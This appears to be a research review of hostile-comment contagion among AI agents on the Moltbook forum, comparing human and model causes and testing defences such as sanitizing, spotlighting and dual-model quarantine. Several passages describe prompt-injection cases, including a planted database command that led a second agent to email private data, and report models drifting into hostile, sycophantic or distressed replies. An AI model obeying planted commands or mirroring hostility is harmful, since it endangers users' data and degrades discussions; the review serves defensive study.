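Toxic posts may attract extra comments, but even if 10% of all comments were under them, the ratio would be 3.8. Toxic comments therefore seem to cluster strongly under toxic posts, although most appear under posts that aren't toxic.

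### Shared topics and unreliable labels

Topics probably explain some of the clustering. In *Humans welcome to observe*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to label 44,376 posts from Moltbook's first days. Its labels matched human labels on 92% of a test sample. It labeled 10.4% of all posts toxic, compared with 36.9% of posts about politics, and 93% of posts about technology completely safe. An agent that comments on a political post will usually write about politics too, and may be hostile for that reason alone.

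Broad topics can't fully explain why toxic comments appear under toxic posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted texts into nine topics and gave the toxic share for each. Based on those shares, roughly 6% of toxic comments would be under toxic posts if every comment had the same topic as its post and only topic affected the chance of toxicity. The actual figure was 29.8%. Narrower subjects could explain more, such as the dispute over KingMolt, an agent that declared itself ruler of the site and drew both followers and insults.

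The 29.8% is doubtful because of how the researchers labelled the texts. They gave each text the label of the most similar group of examples in Jiang and colleagues' data. Similarity depends heavily on subject, so a polite comment about a bitter dispute could get the same toxic label as the post above it. The researchers' method rated only 0.2% of political texts safe, whereas Jiang and colleagues had rated 39.7% of political posts safe. Labels that follow the subject this closely would match between posts and comments too often.

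*MoltNet* also relies on a model's labels. The researchers checked the model by testing whether it recognized posts from a token-trading scheme, which shows little about whether it recognizes hostility. Yue and Vance's work on news comments shows that a labeller that makes the same mistakes on a parent post and its reply can make contagion appear where there is none.

### Who writes on Moltbook?

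Some of Moltbook's hostility may come from people. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed. The news site 404 Media found that a security hole let people post as any agent.

Li tried to identify human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent that runs on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while a person can tell it to post at any moment. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in the first two weeks, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous. Another 54.8% posted so irregularly that Li considers them influenced by people, and the rest were unclear.

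The 54.8% is probably too high. On February 5, during the period Li studied, Moltbook changed the interval between agents' visits from four hours to 30 minutes. The checklist also lets the agent decide whether to post on each visit. An agent could therefore post at irregular times without any human help.

Other evidence also suggests that people staged some of the hostility. Moltbook shut down for 44 hours after the security breach, and owners then had to log their agents in again. Posts attacking humanity fell from 0.43% of all posts before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards. Li takes this as a sign that people had been behind these posts. If people also sent their agents to join fights, hostile threads would contain more hostile replies than the models would have written on their own.

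Automated spam has the opposite effect on the figures. A comment that ignores its post can't pick up the post's tone, so many such comments would make contagion look weaker than it is among agents that do respond to what they read. In Li's data, four accounts wrote 32% of the comments, almost all of them on February 5 and often within seconds of one another. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 64.6% of the links between comments and posts involved no argument for or against the post.

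## Do people and models turn hostile for the same reasons?

People and models can both write nastier replies after reading a nasty thread, but their reasons only partly overlap. An insulted person may be angry or want revenge, while a model can write the same reply just because insults often follow insults in the text it learned from. The closest similarity is that both seem to use the comments already in a thread as a guide to what kind of reply belongs there.

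### Why people turn hostile

A bad mood makes people more hostile, whatever they have just read. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, failing a quiz increased trolling even under harmless comments. CNN's records show a similar pattern. Readers flagged more posts late at night and on Mondays, when moods tend to be worse. The difference is tiny, though. The same users had 4.3% of their posts flagged between 11 pm and 5 am, compared with 4.1% between 6 am and noon.

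People also learn what a forum allows from its hostile comments. Cheng and colleagues suggest that many readers react negatively to an article but don't say so until other comments make it seem acceptable. The CNN data offer some support for this. When one of the first four posts in a branch was flagged, readers were more likely to flag the fifth if the flagged post came fourth than if it came first. People may judge what is acceptable by the most recent posts, although direct retorts to the fourth post would produce the same pattern.

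Retaliation usually starts with a personal attack. In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper compare an insult to a debt that the other person can settle with an insult of similar force. They consider the pressure to settle it mainly moral. However, people attacked by several others at once tend to retaliate less. Revenge is only one motive for hostility. *Do Dark Humour Users Have Dark Tendencies?* cites interviews in which self-confessed trolls in online games named revenge, enjoyment and thrills as goals.

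Some people are hostile because they want to be noticed. *Troll story* includes attention-seeking in its definition of a troll. The Reddit study by Jackson and colleagues suggests that ordinary users also turn negative to stand out, especially in friendly threads.

### Possible causes in models

The simplest explanation for why models turn hostile is that they predict text that fits the thread, and insults often fit a hostile one. In the parking disputes in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, ChatGPT predicted a sharp remark for a polite newcomer. When the researchers asked it to explain the remark, it answered that bystanders often step in to calm such fights. That answer describes a typical scene and mentions no grievance, which is consistent with prediction, but a model's explanation of its own output is weak evidence of how it produced that output.

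A more specific version of this explanation is that the thread changes which kind of speaker the model imitates. Alignment training makes a helpful assistant by far the most likely speaker, but a thread full of insults could make another, such as an angry forum user, more likely than before. A change of speaker would affect the whole reply, not just a few words.

Training may also give models a habit of agreeing with people, which researchers call sycophancy. A model with this habit might side with hostile commenters even if it had no tendency to be rude.

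### A thread as evidence about the speaker

The idea that a thread changes the likely speaker can be expressed mathematically. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) treat the text in a model's context as evidence that updates the odds of different ways of responding. When context changes a model's behaviour in this way without changing its parameters, it is called in-context learning.

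As an illustration, suppose that a model can reply in either a civil or a hostile register, and that before it reads the thread the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of the civil one. Suppose also that each hostile comment favours the hostile register by 3 to 1. After n hostile comments:

P(hostile register) = 3ⁿ / (3ⁿ + 99)

The table compares this model with one whose prior odds are 9,999 to 1, as they might be after stronger alignment training.

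| Hostile comments | Prior odds 99 to 1 | Prior odds 9,999 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 45% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 88% | 7% |
| 8 | 99% | 40% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why a short test could mislead. The second model almost never writes a hostile reply after four hostile comments, but it does so about half the time after eight.

Bigelow and colleagues tested their version of the account mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They filled its context with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant had answered yes-or-no questions in character as, for example, a narcissist or a psychopath. They then asked whether a new statement was something the model would say. As the number of examples grew, the probability of an answer in character rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities in data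 the researchers had not used to fit it.

Each new example counted for less than the one before, unlike in the illustration. For N examples, their formula is:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the logarithm of the prior odds of the new behaviour, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly further examples lose their force. The illustration corresponds to α = 0. If α were 0.5, also an invented value, four hostile comments would count as two and sixteen as four. The first model would then reach 45% after sixteen comments instead of four. The second would need about 70 comments to reach 50%, instead of between eight and nine. The protection that strong prior odds give therefore depends heavily on α.

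The researchers also changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. When they added a pattern associated with a personality type, the model needed fewer examples to show that personality, as though the prior odds had changed. This supports the idea that context and internal state combine in a fairly simple way, at least in a small model answering yes-or-no questions.

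### Does the account fit hostile threads?

Bigelow and colleagues used personality questions and a sentence-labelling task, not hostile threads. More importantly, the examples in their personality tests were the assistant's own earlier answers. In the Denver thread, the insults come from other people, and chat software can mark them as other people's messages. A stranger's insult is much weaker evidence of how the agent should speak than the agent's own earlier answers, and training could teach a model to give such insults almost no weight.

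A model may have more trouble recovering from its own words than from someone else's. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models the beginning of an extremely distressed reply and had them continue it. None of the models reliably recovered. An agent that has written one rude comment in a thread could therefore be more likely to turn hostile than one that has only read rude comments.

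Figures for people are surprisingly close to the illustration's 3 to 1. On CNN, the first flagged post in a branch multiplied the odds that readers would flag a newcomer's fifth post by 3.7, and each of the next three multiplied them by about 2.3 on average. But contagion probably doesn't explain all of that rise, so the similar figures don't show that people and models turn hostile for similar reasons.

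Some evidence suggests that models don't simply match the tone of a prompt. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) found that GPT-4 rarely answered negative prompts negatively and usually returned to a neutral or positive tone. On sensitive subjects such as politics, the prompt's tone made almost no difference. Very strong prior odds against a hostile register would explain this. So would a third register, that of a call centre worker who stays calm with an angry customer, because a hostile message is evidence for that register too. Adding registers makes the account more realistic but harder to disprove, since almost any reply would fit one of them.

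Google's Gemma models show more clearly that a model can react to hostility without returning it. Soligo and colleagues gave models tasks, many of them impossible number puzzles, and rejected every answer, sometimes neutrally and sometimes with insults such as "This is pathetic." Another model scored the replies for frustration from 0 to 10. In an eight-turn test, more than 70% of Gemma 3 27B's conversations scored at least 5, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth.

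All the rejections in that test were neutral, so insults were not necessary. Repeated rejection seems to have made Gemma's replies despairing rather than vengeful. Gemma tended to blame itself, not the user. In a more open-ended test that included dismissal and threats, it expressed more fear, depression and frustration than the other models tested, but not more anger.

Models may learn to express distress from human writing, but the training that follows the text-predicting stage has a large influence on how easily a conversation brings it out. Soligo and colleagues compared versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo from before and after that later training. The three models behaved much alike before it, but it increased distress in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. When given a neutral opening to a reply, Gemma continued with strong frustration 6% of the time after the training, compared with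 2% before.

### Measurements inside models

Researchers can also look for a change of speaker in a model's activations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles and recorded the average activations for each. The roles differed most along a line with characters such as consultants and reviewers at one end and ghosts and bards at the other, and the models' usual assistant was close to the consultants. They defined an "assistant axis" as the difference between a model's usual activations and its average activations when playing a role, so a reply's position on the axis shows how close the model is to its usual character.

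The method resembles that of *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). According to Lu and colleagues, that paper showed that character traits can correspond to directions in a model's activations, and that training can push a model along those directions.

The assistant axis is somewhat related to tone. In Llama, "petty" and "sarcastic" were among the traits least similar to the usual assistant. But distance from the assistant doesn't measure hostility. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from it, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. If a hostile thread moved a model along the axis, a researcher would still have to check whether the model's replies became less civil.

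Lu and colleagues tested the three models in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near their usual character when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI. The conversations were not hostile threads, so they don't show whether insults have the same effect.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a reply's position on the axis depends mostly on the latest user message. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. If this also holds for hostile threads, the newcomer's polite question would protect the Denver agent from much of the effect of the quarrel above it.

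That would be a problem for the simple version of the inference account, in which the order of the comments doesn't matter. But a message about debugging or grief also shows what the rest of the conversation is about, so the earlier text may matter more than these figures indicate.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Soligo and colleagues measured signs of emotion in Gemma's middle layers and found that these fell when further training reduced its visible distress. Such measurements could detect an effect of hostile text even when the model's reply is polite. They don't show that a model feels angry, and Soligo and colleagues leave open whether Gemma's outbursts reflect an internal state, role-play or learned patterns of writing.

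### Mirroring the user

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied models' habit of agreeing with users, using two weeks of real conversations between a chatbot and 38 people, who sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave several models accounts of personal conflicts and checked how often the advice avoided telling the person they had done anything wrong.

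Adding a short profile of the user, drawn from the conversations, increased this kind of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. For these models, the profile had a larger effect than the conversations. Llama 4 Scout reacted to the conversations but not to the profile. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either, so giving a model more context doesn't always increase agreement.

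Conversations that had nothing to do with the user still made Llama 4 Scout 15% more agreeable and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9% more agreeable. But political explanations reflected a person's views more closely only when the model could work out those views from the conversations. That pattern fits the inference account better than it fits a general habit of agreeing.

Jain and colleagues measured agreement and political viewpoint, not hostility. Their results matter most for an agent that posts on behalf of one person. If the person's profile records a long feud with another member, the agent might take the person's side in a new thread before anyone has been rude.

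### Predictions that separate the causes

The causes lead to different expectations about when a hostile reply should appear.

| Cause | After the thread is gone | As hostile comments increase | If the replier is the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad mood (people) | Effect lasts, then fades | Stronger | Stronger |
| Learning what is allowed (people) | Lasts on the same forum | Stronger | Little difference |
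| Retaliation (people) | Lasts towards the attacker | Stronger if more of them are personal | Much stronger |
| Wanting to stand out (people) | Ends | Weaker | Little difference |
| Predicting fitting text (models) | Ends unless notes remain | Usually stronger | Depends on how people usually reply |
| Inferring a hostile speaker (models) | Ends unless notes remain | Slow, then sudden | Depends on which speaker the insult suggests |
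| Habit of agreeing (models) | Ends unless notes remain | Depends on who is hostile | Depends on whose side the model takes |

People and models differ most clearly in whether hostility carries over from one discussion to the next. CNN users seemed to bring a little hostility into their next discussion, but a model without notes from earlier discussions brings none. The weak next-day effect on Moltbook is consistent with this, although shared topics make it hard to interpret.

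An agent with notes falls somewhere in between. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini with only a running summary of the conversation, without the hostile message. The hostile agent raised the average toxicity of the other agents' replies by 0.012 on Detoxify's scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.268 when they could read the full conversation. The 0.012 figure may be too low, because one reply in twenty in the hostile runs scored about 0.68 or more, which alone would put the average at 0.034 or higher. Replies in the neutral runs of a related test averaged only 0.001. A summary therefore seems to pass on some hostility, but much less than the full thread does.

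Wang and colleagues found that several hostile messages had a stronger effect than one, whether the conversation was a single chain or had many branches. Both prediction and inference could explain this result. To distinguish them, a study would have to add hostile comments one at a time and look for the sudden rise that Bigelow and colleagues found with personality questions.

The Hong Kong forum data give some evidence on whether the target matters for people, since copying peers contributed more to the spread of swearing than reacting to personal attacks did. Soligo and colleagues aimed all their insults at the model, and the parking study had ChatGPT speak for other people, so neither study compares targets. A fair comparison would direct the same insult at the agent, the newcomer or a stranger. Even then, a stronger reaction to personal insults would not prove that the model was retaliating,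 because it could be reproducing how people retaliate in the text it learned to predict.

### Is "contagion" the wrong word for models?

One objection is that the word suggests an infection that stays in its host, which doesn't happen in a model that keeps no notes. Tantucci and Culpeper similarly warn that when they write that ChatGPT "expresses impoliteness", they don't mean that it has intentions. Wang and colleagues instead use the term contamination, which places the problem in the stored text, and call the model's part in it "register-matching".

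These terms describe what happens in a single model better than "contagion" does. "Contagion" also makes it easy to imagine that an agent has caught a temper and needs time to cool down.

The word "contagion" is easier to defend when it describes a whole thread, where one agent's hostile reply can make the next agent's reply hostile too. It is also a metaphor when applied to people, who turn hostile for reasons ranging from anger to showing off. If the word means only that a toxic reply becomes more likely, it makes no claim about the cause, so the same measure can cover people and models.

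## Does it help to clean or quarantine what the agent reads?

A hostile thread affects a model's reply only through the model's context, so an operator can protect an agent by changing what it reads. Sanitizing removes or rewrites toxic text before a model reads or stores it. In quarantine, one model reads the hostile text and passes only limited, structured information to the model that replies.

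Wang and colleagues found that sanitizing each message before other agents read it removed almost all of the measured effect in simulated threads. Quarantine comes from research on hidden commands, so the main reason to expect it to help against a hostile tone is how it works.

### One hostile agent and the neutral agents after it

Each simulated discussion began with a post from r/politics, Reddit's forum for American politics. The researchers left out posts that scored above 0.5 on Detoxify. One agent replied to the post, and other agents continued the thread. The researchers ran 200 pairs of simulations. In each pair, the first replier was hostile in one run and constructive in the other. The later agents were always neutral, and both runs used the same random seed. In the main experiment, all the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, and the thread was a single chain, four levels deep.

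The simplest measure is the average shift in toxicity:

average shift = average toxicity of later agents' replies in the hostile run − the same average in the neutral run

An operator might also check an agent's running summary with a toxicity classifier. To find out what such a check would miss, Wang and colleagues looked only at replies written after a summary that scored below 0.5:

hidden gap = average toxicity of replies after a clean-looking summary in hostile runs − the same average in neutral runs

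They call this the sub-threshold propagation gap. The table gives both measures for GPT-4o mini. For the hostile runs, it also gives the average score of the last reply in the thread and the score that the most toxic 5% of later replies reached.

| What the later agents read | Average shift | Hidden gap | Last reply | Top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full thread | 0.268 | – | 0.143 | 0.93 |
| Parent only | 0.166 | – | 0.017 | 0.90 |
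| Summary only | 0.012 | 0.097 | 0.033 | 0.68 |
| Summary and parent | 0.168 | 0.140 | 0.147 | 0.93 |
| Same, with finished summaries rewritten | 0.024 | 0.086 | 0.045 | 0.41 |
| Same, with toxic replies left out of the summary | 0.041 | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.68 |
| Same, with toxic replies blanked out before storage | 0.003 | 0.0004 | 0.026 | 0.26 |
| Same, with toxic replies rewritten before storage | 0.007 | 0.0006 | 0.015 | 0.28 |

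With the full thread in view, later replies averaged 0.269 in the hostile runs and 0.001 in the neutral ones. If a hostile reply scores about 0.9 and a civil one about zero, an average of 0.269 means that about three in ten replies were hostile, rather than that every reply was slightly rude.

Agents that read only the parent message no longer saw the original hostile message after one step, though a rude reply could still pass its tone on to the next. By the last reply, the average had fallen to 0.017. Limiting an agent to the parent message therefore does little for the agent that answers the hostile message, but it seems to help the thread recover.

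A hostile message also had less effect in threads with many branches. The average shift was 0.107 when each message drew three replies and 0.025 when each drew five, even though the agents could see every earlier message. Civil messages probably diluted the hostile one. When the hostile agent replied several times, the shifts rose to 0.225 and 0.060.

### Can a clean summary carry hostility?

When agents read a summary and the parent, every stored summary scored below 0.5, so a check at that threshold would have passed them all. The replies that followed still averaged 0.141 in the hostile runs and 0.001 in the neutral ones, a hidden gap of 0.140. Wang and colleagues call this memory laundering. In their account, the summary drops the insults but keeps the hostile framing, and the framing makes the next agent hostile.

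Some of the gap must have another source, because these agents also read the parent in its original words. When the researchers removed the parent, the gap was 0.097, but the average shift in the same runs was only 0.012. These figures are hard to reconcile, because all the summaries looked clean and so the two measures should cover nearly the same replies.

The last replies are better evidence that summaries matter. They averaged 0.017 when agents read only the parent and 0.147 when agents also read a summary. The average shift was almost the same, so the summary seems to have prolonged the hostility rather than strengthened it. In the Denver thread, a note that the discussion "has become heated" could prolong the hostility long after agents stopped seeing the insults.

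Wang and colleagues also report that the gap stays at about 0.14 however strict the check is, with at least 99% of summaries scoring below even 0.03. That can't be right. If 99% of summaries scored below 0.03 and the rest below 0.5, the average could be at most:

0.99 × 0.03 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.035

The average in the hostile runs was 0.085. The result for the usual threshold of 0.5 may still hold, but the paper doesn't show that a stricter check would miss as much.

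### Cleaning before or after the summary

Rewriting finished summaries left a hidden gap of 0.086, while cleaning toxic replies before storing them left a gap of less than 0.001. Wang and colleagues conclude that operators should clean replies before summarizing them. This is sensible because a classifier can recognize an insult more easily than a slanted account of one.

However, their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Cleaning a reply before storage also cleans the parent that the next agent reads, whereas rewriting the summary leaves the original parent unchanged. Another defence also acted before summarization, by keeping toxic replies out of the summary, but it still left a gap of 0.103. The agents in those runs could read a toxic parent, which probably explains much of that gap.

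The figures for rewritten summaries have a further problem. The published rule rewrites a summary only if it scores above 0.5, and no summary scored that high in the runs without a defence. The rule should have changed almost nothing, yet the average shift fell from 0.168 to 0.024, so something else must have differed between the two sets of runs.

The near-zero gap after early cleaning is easier to believe but less surprising, because once the software has cleaned the first replier's insults, the hostile and neutral runs are almost the same conversation. The result confirms that the insults caused the later hostility, and that a cleaner triggered by Detoxify can catch insults as blatant as these. It is weaker evidence that cleaning would work on a thread full of veiled digs that score 0.3.

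Research on planted commands supports the advice about timing. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) found that summarizing could turn outside text into a note that appeared to have more authority than its source. In one test with Qwen2.5-3B, the immediate attack success rate was only 0.083, but the rate of such laundering was 0.990. Filtering by source did not work after the summary was written. An operator who wants to clean up an agent's notes later should therefore record which messages each note came from.

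### The same defences on Llama

Wang and colleagues compared more defences on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, again with 200 pairs of runs:

- The output filter replaced any reply that scored above 0.5 with a neutral placeholder.
- Transcript control rewrote such replies before they entered the thread.
- Memory control rewrote summaries that scored above 0.5.
- DPO trained the model to favour the calmer of two replies to a hostile thread.

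| Defence | Average shift | Hidden gap | Top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.130 | 0.015 | 0.90 |
| Output filter | 0.061 | 0.014 | 0.65 |
| DPO | 0.061 | 0.009 | 0.78 |
| Transcript control | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.17 |
| Memory control | 0.081 | 0.003 | 0.76 |
| Transcript and memory control | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.14 |
| Transcript control and DPO | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.20 |
| Memory control and DPO | 0.041 | 0.002 | 0.49 |
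| All three | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

Transcript control was the best single defence and cut the average shift by 76%. Adding memory control raised the reduction to 92%, and then adding DPO raised it to 95%. The gain from DPO could be due to chance, because the shift fell only from 0.011 (standard error 0.004) to 0.006 (standard error 0.003). It is therefore too small to support the researchers' claim that each of the three defences is necessary.

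They also argue that an output filter leaves the cause of the problem in place. But the filter they describe replaces a toxic reply before it enters the thread or the summary, so it also keeps the reply out of later contexts. On GPT-4o mini, blanking out toxic replies worked at least as well as rewriting them. It is unclear why a similar step on Llama left a shift twice as large as rewriting did.

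Without any defence, the hidden gap on Llama was only 0.015, about a tenth of the figure for GPT-4o mini, and with a standard error of 0.008 it may be zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Llama's safety training is stronger, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Llama's average shift of 0.130 was not far below GPT-4o mini's 0.168. The evidence that clean-looking summaries carry hostility therefore comes almost entirely from GPT-4o mini, a small model released in 2024.

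All of these figures depend on Detoxify, which both triggered the cleaning and scored the result. A rewrite that replaced an insult with a sneer Detoxify doesn't detect would count as a success. Detoxify may also have flagged replies that only quoted an insult. Later agents had insults to quote only in the hostile runs, and cleaning removed those insults, so both the harm from hostility and the benefit of cleaning may look larger than they were. Wang and colleagues recommend checking the results with other classifiers and human judges. They also want defences to keep a discussion coherent and relevant, but they report only measures of toxicity.

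### Other ways to clean the context

Cleaning had much the same effect on older models. *CMD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used Perspective to find the toxic parts of prompts and masked them before GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct continued the text. More toxic unmasked prompts led to more toxic continuations, and masking significantly reduced the toxicity of the continuations.

The same models were bad at cleaning prompts themselves. When asked to find the toxic segments, they found between 4% and 13% of them. Tang and colleagues therefore trained models to clean a prompt and then continue it safely. For Llama 2 7B, the share of toxic prompts that led to toxic text fell from 79% to 6%. This training also steered the models away from toxic continuations, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the cleaning alone.

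Heavy rewriting also changed what the prompts meant. Text from a separate paraphrasing tool scored 73 for similarity to the original, while text from the trained model, which changed less, scored 86. In an argument about facts, a loose paraphrase could change who claimed what.

In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023), a model rewrites its context to leave out whatever would harm the answer, then answers from the rewritten version. According to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), this improved results on questions, maths problems and longer texts when the prompt contained opinions or irrelevant details. An operator could instead ask the model to leave out insults. But the rewriting model reads the whole quarrel and writes free text, so some of the hostile tone could remain in the rewritten version.

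### What a cleaner gets wrong

A cleaner has to decide which comments are toxic, and it will make mistakes in both directions. On the news comments that Yue and Vance studied, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 65% of the toxic comments and 19% of the others. If a cleaner relied on those flags, 1,000 comments with the crowd's toxicity rate of 7.6% would give:

toxic comments cleaned: 76 × 65% ≈ 49

harmless comments altered: 924 × 19% ≈ 176

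The cleaner would miss 27 toxic comments, and 78% of the comments it altered would be harmless. The crowd was probably too lenient, so the true share of harmless comments is likely lower, but the agent would still reply to many people as if they had said something slightly different.

These mistakes could alter more comments from people who swear among friends, or who write in a dialect the classifier has rarely seen, than from others. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues found that Perspective linked incivility with words that merely name a social group, so a cleaner built on such scores might also remove people's descriptions of who they are. If the cleaner blanked out these comments, the agent would see little of what some members wrote.

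A cleaner could easily miss sarcasm, such as the reply "95 °C, genius". If it removes a crude insult but leaves the sarcastic reply, the person who was attacked may look like the one who started the quarrel.

Cleaning can also hide threats, which is a more serious problem. Suppose the third commenter in the Denver thread also writes, "I know which building you live in." A classifier trained on rude language might miss that sentence and flag the word "moron" beside it. If the cleaner then rewrites the whole comment politely, it may remove the only sign of danger. Insults can also be evidence when a moderator needs to show that one member has harassed another for weeks.

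An operator can avoid most of this loss by cleaning a copy and keeping the original in a record that moderators can read but the replying model can't. The agent should quote only from the original, preferably through software that copies the exact words. Otherwise it might attribute a polite paraphrase to someone who never wrote it.

### Marking text as untrusted

A lighter approach leaves the hostile text in place and labels it as someone else's. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes methods meant to stop a model from obeying commands hidden in a document. One method puts a marker before and after the document. Another, called datamarking, replaces every space in the document with a special symbol so that no passage looks like the operator's own words. In the system prompt, the operator explains the marking and tells the model not to change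 its goals or task in response to the text.

Marking leaves the insults in the context, where they can affect a reply without changing the agent's task. For example, the reply "95 °C, genius" is insulting even though it answers the question and obeys no command from the thread.

The way marking works also suggests that it would not remove a hostile tone. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a marker after every eight characters of an email. The markers worked mainly by breaking up the phrases that trigger an attack, and the model could still summarize the emails about as well as before. A model that can summarize an email can presumably also tell that its writer is furious.

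Marking might still help a little. If a hostile thread affects replies by making a hostile speaker seem more likely, as in the account by Bigelow and colleagues, a clear label could help the model distinguish the insults from its own words. Researchers could test this by repeating the paired runs with and without marking. The spotlighting work measures whether models obey commands, so its success rates don't measure effects on tone.

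### From hidden commands to hostile threads

Quarantine began as a way to stop commands hidden in emails and web pages. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, for example to send email. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software carries results between them and shows the privileged model only a label such as "$VAR1" in place of the text.

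CaMeL, a later system from Google DeepMind, develops this idea. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the privileged model writes a short program for the task before any model reads the untrusted text. The program can call the quarantined model when it needs something from that text. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the quarantined model extracts structured information, and the software stores each value with a tag that limits how the program may use it. A planted command can then corrupt a value but can't add a step to the program.

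These designs can give strong guarantees about actions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that one version with tags stays secure however the quarantined model behaves. But these guarantees don't cover tone. On the cooking forum, the privileged model might have the quarantined model write a reply to the newcomer and then have the software post it. The program would run as planned, but the quarantined model would have read every insult before writing the reply.

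*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) identifies the same weakness in an email assistant. If the quarantined model drafts a reply, an attacker can still influence the reply's wording, even though the main model never sees the draft. To protect the tone, a model that hasn't read the thread has to write the reply.

That model still needs to know what to answer. Willison allows one kind of result, a choice from a fixed set of categories, to pass directly between the two models, and software can check that choice. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) extends this to whole forms. Each field must hold a number, a yes or no, or an option from a list the designer wrote in advance, so it can't contain a command or an insult.

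### Quarantining the Denver thread

Suppose the third commenter in the Denver thread has also denied that altitude affects boiling and made the threat about the woman's building before the newcomer asks the agent about boiling water.

First, the forum's software numbers the comments and sends them to a reader model, which can't post anything. The reader fills in a form like this one:

| Field | Allowed values | Entry | Recipient |
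|---|---|---|---|
| Question | One of 40 common questions, or "other" | Boiling temperature | Replying model |
| Place | One of 500 cities, or "none" | Denver | Replying model |
| Claim about altitude | "Matters", "doesn't matter" or "no claim" | Doesn't matter | Replying model |
| Threat | "None", "possible" or "clear" | Possible | Moderator |
| Comment containing the threat | A number | 3 | Moderator |

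Next, ordinary software checks every entry and rejects the form if any value is not on the list. It sends the possible threat to a human moderator with the original comment attached. The replying model receives its system prompt and the first three fields. Those fields show that someone asked about the boiling temperature in Denver and that someone else denied that altitude affects it. The model can then give the temperature and explain the effect of altitude, which also corrects the false claim. The software posts the answer under the newcomer's comment.

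The "threat" field goes only to the moderator because information about a quarrel can itself affect the tone of a reply. A field such as "mood of the thread: hostile" contains no insult, but it signals to the replying model that the conversation is hostile, much as the summaries did in Wang and colleagues' experiment. A free-text field for "other remarks" would be worse, since the reader could put anything in it.

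Peters-Gill and colleagues show how such an opening can appear when several agents work together. In one example, CaMeL protected each of two agents separately. The first agent summarized a database that contained a planted command and put the summary into its request to the second. The second agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed private data to the attacker. On their test set, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with separate protection, and never when the agents also kept trusted instructions apart from untrusted data. In the same way, a model that reads a thread could pass a hostile summary to the model that writes the reply.

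### How much can the form let through?

The replying model sees only the form, so two threads that produce the same form give every possible reply the same probability. If the reader fills in the form identically with and without the insults, there is no contagion. More generally:

P(toxic reply | thread with the insults) − P(toxic reply | same thread without them) ≤ P(the insults change the form)

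If insults change the form in 4% of threads, they can raise the share of toxic replies by at most 4 percentage points. The real increase should be far smaller, because even a changed form contains only neutral entries. An angry thread might lead the reader to choose the wrong city or miss a claim, and the agent's reply would then be polite but wrong.

This also makes quarantine easier to test than cleaning. An operator can run the reader on pairs of threads, one with insults and one without, and count how often the forms differ. The test doesn't need thousands of replies to detect a rare outburst. It also doesn't need a toxicity classifier, whose mistakes about sarcasm or the word "you" could distort the results.

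The quarantined model can still mislead the replying model. Jacob and colleagues point out that an attacker could get the quarantined model to fill in a form with irrelevant information. On a forum, a vocal majority's false claim might be recorded while a less prominent correction is left out. One of the designs by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues limits this influence by using a separate copy of the model to read each item, so that one product review can't affect the reading of another. That is harder with a thread, because a comment that calls "both of them" stupid makes no sense without the two comments before it.

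### What the replying model no longer knows

Jacob and colleagues measured how their forms affected agents' success in three tasks. A shopping agent that received two scores for each review instead of its text succeeded 22.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for an ordinary agent. An agent that arranged meetings from a list of proposed times succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 90%. Both ran on GPT-4o. When an agent running on GPT-5.2 had to fix software bugs from a form instead of the original bug report, its success rate fell from 68.3% to 45.0%. The researchers attribute this drop to the loss of detail that people had explained in ordinary language.

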